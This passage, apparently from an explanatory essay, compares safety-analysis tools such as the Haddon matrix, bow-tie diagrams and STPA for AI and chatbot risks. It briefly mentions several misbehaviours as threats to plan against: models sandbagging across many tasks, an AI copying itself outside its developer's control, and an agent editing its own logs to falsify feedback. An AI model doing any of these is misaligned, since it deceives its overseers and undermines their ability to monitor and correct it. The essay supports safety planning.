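The advice for ordinary violence can therefore be wrong here. A National Academies report on lethal school violence argues that when early prevention is expensive and unreliable, society has to rely more on responding to what it fails to prevent. In extreme cases, a little prevention may be worth much less than a strong response. If no effective response exists, unreliable prevention is a reason not to create the hazard or to keep it small, which are the first two strategies on Haddon's list.

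AI models' limited capabilities may already be reducing risk more than safeguards or training do. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

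That review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions. The conclusion is still worrying, because limited capability is a protection that weakens with each stronger model. A matrix would probably omit this protection, since it isn't a measure anyone took.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the 186-page report, Anthropic formalized its threat model for misalignment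 more than its threat models for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons.

A company can limit the hazard by waiting. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and competitors presumably keep working too.

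The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so the exact number of days deserves little trust. It also leaves out what the company gains from six weeks of security and alignment work, which was the purpose of the delay. But it shows how a matrix can make a measure look more effective than it is, since "Delay training" would fill a pre-event cell as completely as a measure that postponed the danger by a year.

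A planner should also ask whether a safeguard acts before or after the harm. Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, and monitoring that checks records afterward from interventions that block an action. Checking afterward can be enough if the AI has written bad code that engineers can remove. It does little against an irreversible threat, so a planner should count only the blocking measures there.

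Many catastrophes leave plenty to do afterward. Health workers stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak without a vaccine, after about 8,000 people had caught the disease, mainly by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. In *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning*, the matrix's three rows correspond to the usual levels of disease prevention, from avoiding infection to limiting its consequences. If an AI system helped someone release a virus, the post-event row would be full, with entries such as treatment, quarantine and vaccines. Putting such a release in the same table as permanent loss of control would make the release look hopeless or the loss of control look manageable.

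If a planner defines loss of control as the moment when humans can no longer regain control, there are no measures to put in the post-event row. The planner can instead choose an earlier event, such as an AI system first copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control. The later rows can then include tracing the copies, cutting off their computing power and warning other companies. This helps only if people notice the earlier event and have enough time to act.

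### Harms without an event

The chatbot matrix leaves out the disruption of children's social skills, one of the three layers of harm named in the Brookings brief on companion bots. No single harmful reply causes this disruption. A child could have hundreds of pleasant conversations, none of which a filter should stop, and spend less time with friends as a result.

A planner who tries to pick a single event for harm that builds up gradually usually has to choose an arbitrary one, such as the first conversation or the diagnosis of a problem. Either choice puts almost every measure in a single row. Haddon had the same trouble with slow poisoning, which he tried to separate from injury with a 48-hour limit.

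Some harms build up through a feedback loop. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. Police make more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, and software trained on those arrests can send even more police there. Making the model fairer isn't enough to stop the loop, because the bias also comes from how police use the predictions.

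The simplest remedy is to look for a small event that repeats. Dobbe also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and a risk-scoring system played a part. Many of the families went into debt, and some lost their homes. The scandal as a whole has no clear event, but each accusation can be treated as one, and the matrix then works fairly well. Removing ethnicity from the risk score is a pre-event measure, a rule letting families respond to an accusation before they have to repay anything is an event measure, and appeals and debt relief are post-event measures.

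Where there is no small event, the rows can be before, during and after exposure. For harm to a child's social skills, these would hold age limits, daily time limits, and help with making friends again. *A life course approach to injury prevention* extends the time dimension further, across a person's whole life. The ten strategies are another option, since they don't need an event and already cover slow hazards such as lead paint.

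These changes don't help much when the harm is hard to detect in any individual case. Anthropic considers the threat of diffuse sandbagging, where a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, and each piece of work might look like an ordinary mistake. Gradual loss of control, which Chin treats separately from the sudden kind, has the same problem on a larger scale, since people could hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason. For these harms, a planner needs measurements repeated over time and a level that triggers action, which a table of mitigations doesn't provide.

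### Accidents between the cells

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. The car didn't brake. According to Dobbe, US investigators found that the system couldn't have identified the truck, and that its design let the driver rely on it too much and stay disengaged from driving for long periods.

A Haddon matrix for that car would have had reasonable entries for both the driver and the vehicle, since the driver was supposed to stay attentive and the car had automated controls. But the automation made the driver less attentive, and the matrix has no cell for the vehicle's effect on the driver. Researchers on automated cars saw the same gap, so they combined the matrix with the Swiss cheese model.

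Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that this is true of accidents in general. She sees safety as a property of the whole system, including the company and its regulators, and says an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. With John Thomas, she developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which looks for unsafe control instead of broken parts. A *controller* is any person, program or organization that makes decisions about something else, and it relies on feedback to know what is happening.

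Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe four steps in *From Silos to Systems*. Nobody seems to have published an STPA of parent alerts for chatbots, so the following example is only an illustration.

1. *Decide what to prevent.* A *loss* is something that people involved don't want to happen, and a *hazard* is a state of the system that could lead to it. Here the loss is a teenager's death or injury. The hazard is that a teenager is in danger and nobody who could help knows.
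2. *Draw who controls what.* The company sets the rules for alerts, the app decides when to send one, and a parent decides what to do. Arrows show the instructions going one way and the feedback coming back.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst asks of every action how it could lead to the hazard or to some other harm.
4. *Find out how each could happen.* The analyst looks for missing feedback, bad decision rules and false beliefs, and turns what turns up into requirements.

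Dobbe, following Leveson, lists four ways in which control can go wrong. For the alert they would look like this.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act | The app sends no alert because its age check has taken the teenager for an adult |
| The action is itself unsafe | The alert goes to a parent who abuses the teenager |
| The timing is wrong | The alert arrives the next morning |
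| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The app sends one alert and nothing more as the conversation gets worse |

The fourth step explains the missing alert. The app's picture of the user, which STPA calls its *process model*, is wrong, and the app can't detect the error. It also gets no information about whether a parent has read an alert. This gap leads to a requirement such as "if no parent responds within ten minutes, offer the teenager a direct connection to a crisis line". The matrix had "parent alert" in one cell and "a parent who acts" in another, but it didn't prompt anyone to ask what the app should do when the parent doesn't act.

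Rismani and colleagues tested whether the method suits AI by applying it to three systems. One was a simple statistical model that Dutch developers were designing to warn of blood infections in premature babies. The others were a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, and a text-to-image generator. The researchers found the main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations. The analysis could reveal hazards that arise when several minor issues add up, and could trace each harm to someone able to reduce it. They turned the results into a guideline called PHASE for people with no training in system safety.

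The findings are good evidence that STPA is usable for AI, but weak evidence that it makes AI safer. They come mostly from the researchers' reflections on their own analyses, plus comments from four people who tried an early draft of the guideline. Showing that STPA finds hazards other methods miss would require separate teams to analyze the same system with different methods.

STPA has drawbacks too. It can produce a long list of unsafe actions, and it doesn't rank them by likelihood. Dobbe follows Leveson in distrusting probabilities for this purpose, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. When the system being controlled is an AI agent that can reach the controls, the diagram also has to show that access. For example, an agent that can edit its own logs could falsify the feedback.

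### Choosing a tool for the question

Other diagrams keep more of the order of events than a matrix does. The Swiss cheese model shows that harm occurs only when every safeguard fails, but it makes the failures look unrelated, when a common cause can produce them together.

A *bow-tie diagram* puts one event in the middle, with lines connecting it to possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Barriers are marked on each line. The left and right halves correspond roughly to Haddon's pre-event and post-event rows, but a bow-tie also shows which barrier stops which cause. A bow-tie for the hospital network would show staff training as a barrier only against tricking staff.

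A *pathway model* follows one danger step by step. For biological weapons, Chin starts with a hazard (a model with dangerous capabilities), then an event (someone releases a biological agent), and ends with the consequence (mass injury and death). Each step in between is a place to intervene. Chin calls capability the hazard because the same knowledge can serve medicine or an attack. In the chatbot matrix, the hazard was the output instead.

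Chin modeled six risks this way, including cyberattacks and both kinds of loss of control. He recommends traditional methods for risks that follow a straight path from cause to harm, and STPA for those with feedback loops or cascades. One of his examples is a tightly optimized supply chain, in which a small disruption spreads until the whole system fails.

| Question | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
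| What kinds of measure have we overlooked? | Haddon matrix or the ten strategies | Doesn't show how measures depend on each other |
| Which barrier stops which cause of this event? | Bow-tie diagram | Needs one clear event |
| How could this danger lead to harm, step by step? | Pathway model | Covers only the paths someone thought of |
| What is left if one safeguard fails? | Swiss cheese model, with the layer formula | Easily hides a common cause |
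| Which decision, delay or missing report could cause harm? | STPA | Takes more work and doesn't rank the results |
| What would an opponent do next? | Red-teaming | Only as good as the people attacking |

A school deciding how to handle chatbots could reasonably use only the matrix, because the school controls few parts of the system and mainly needs ideas. A company that runs AI agents with access to its own systems should go further. It decides what the agents may do, who sees the alarms and who can stop a test, and STPA is the only tool in the table that examines those decisions together.
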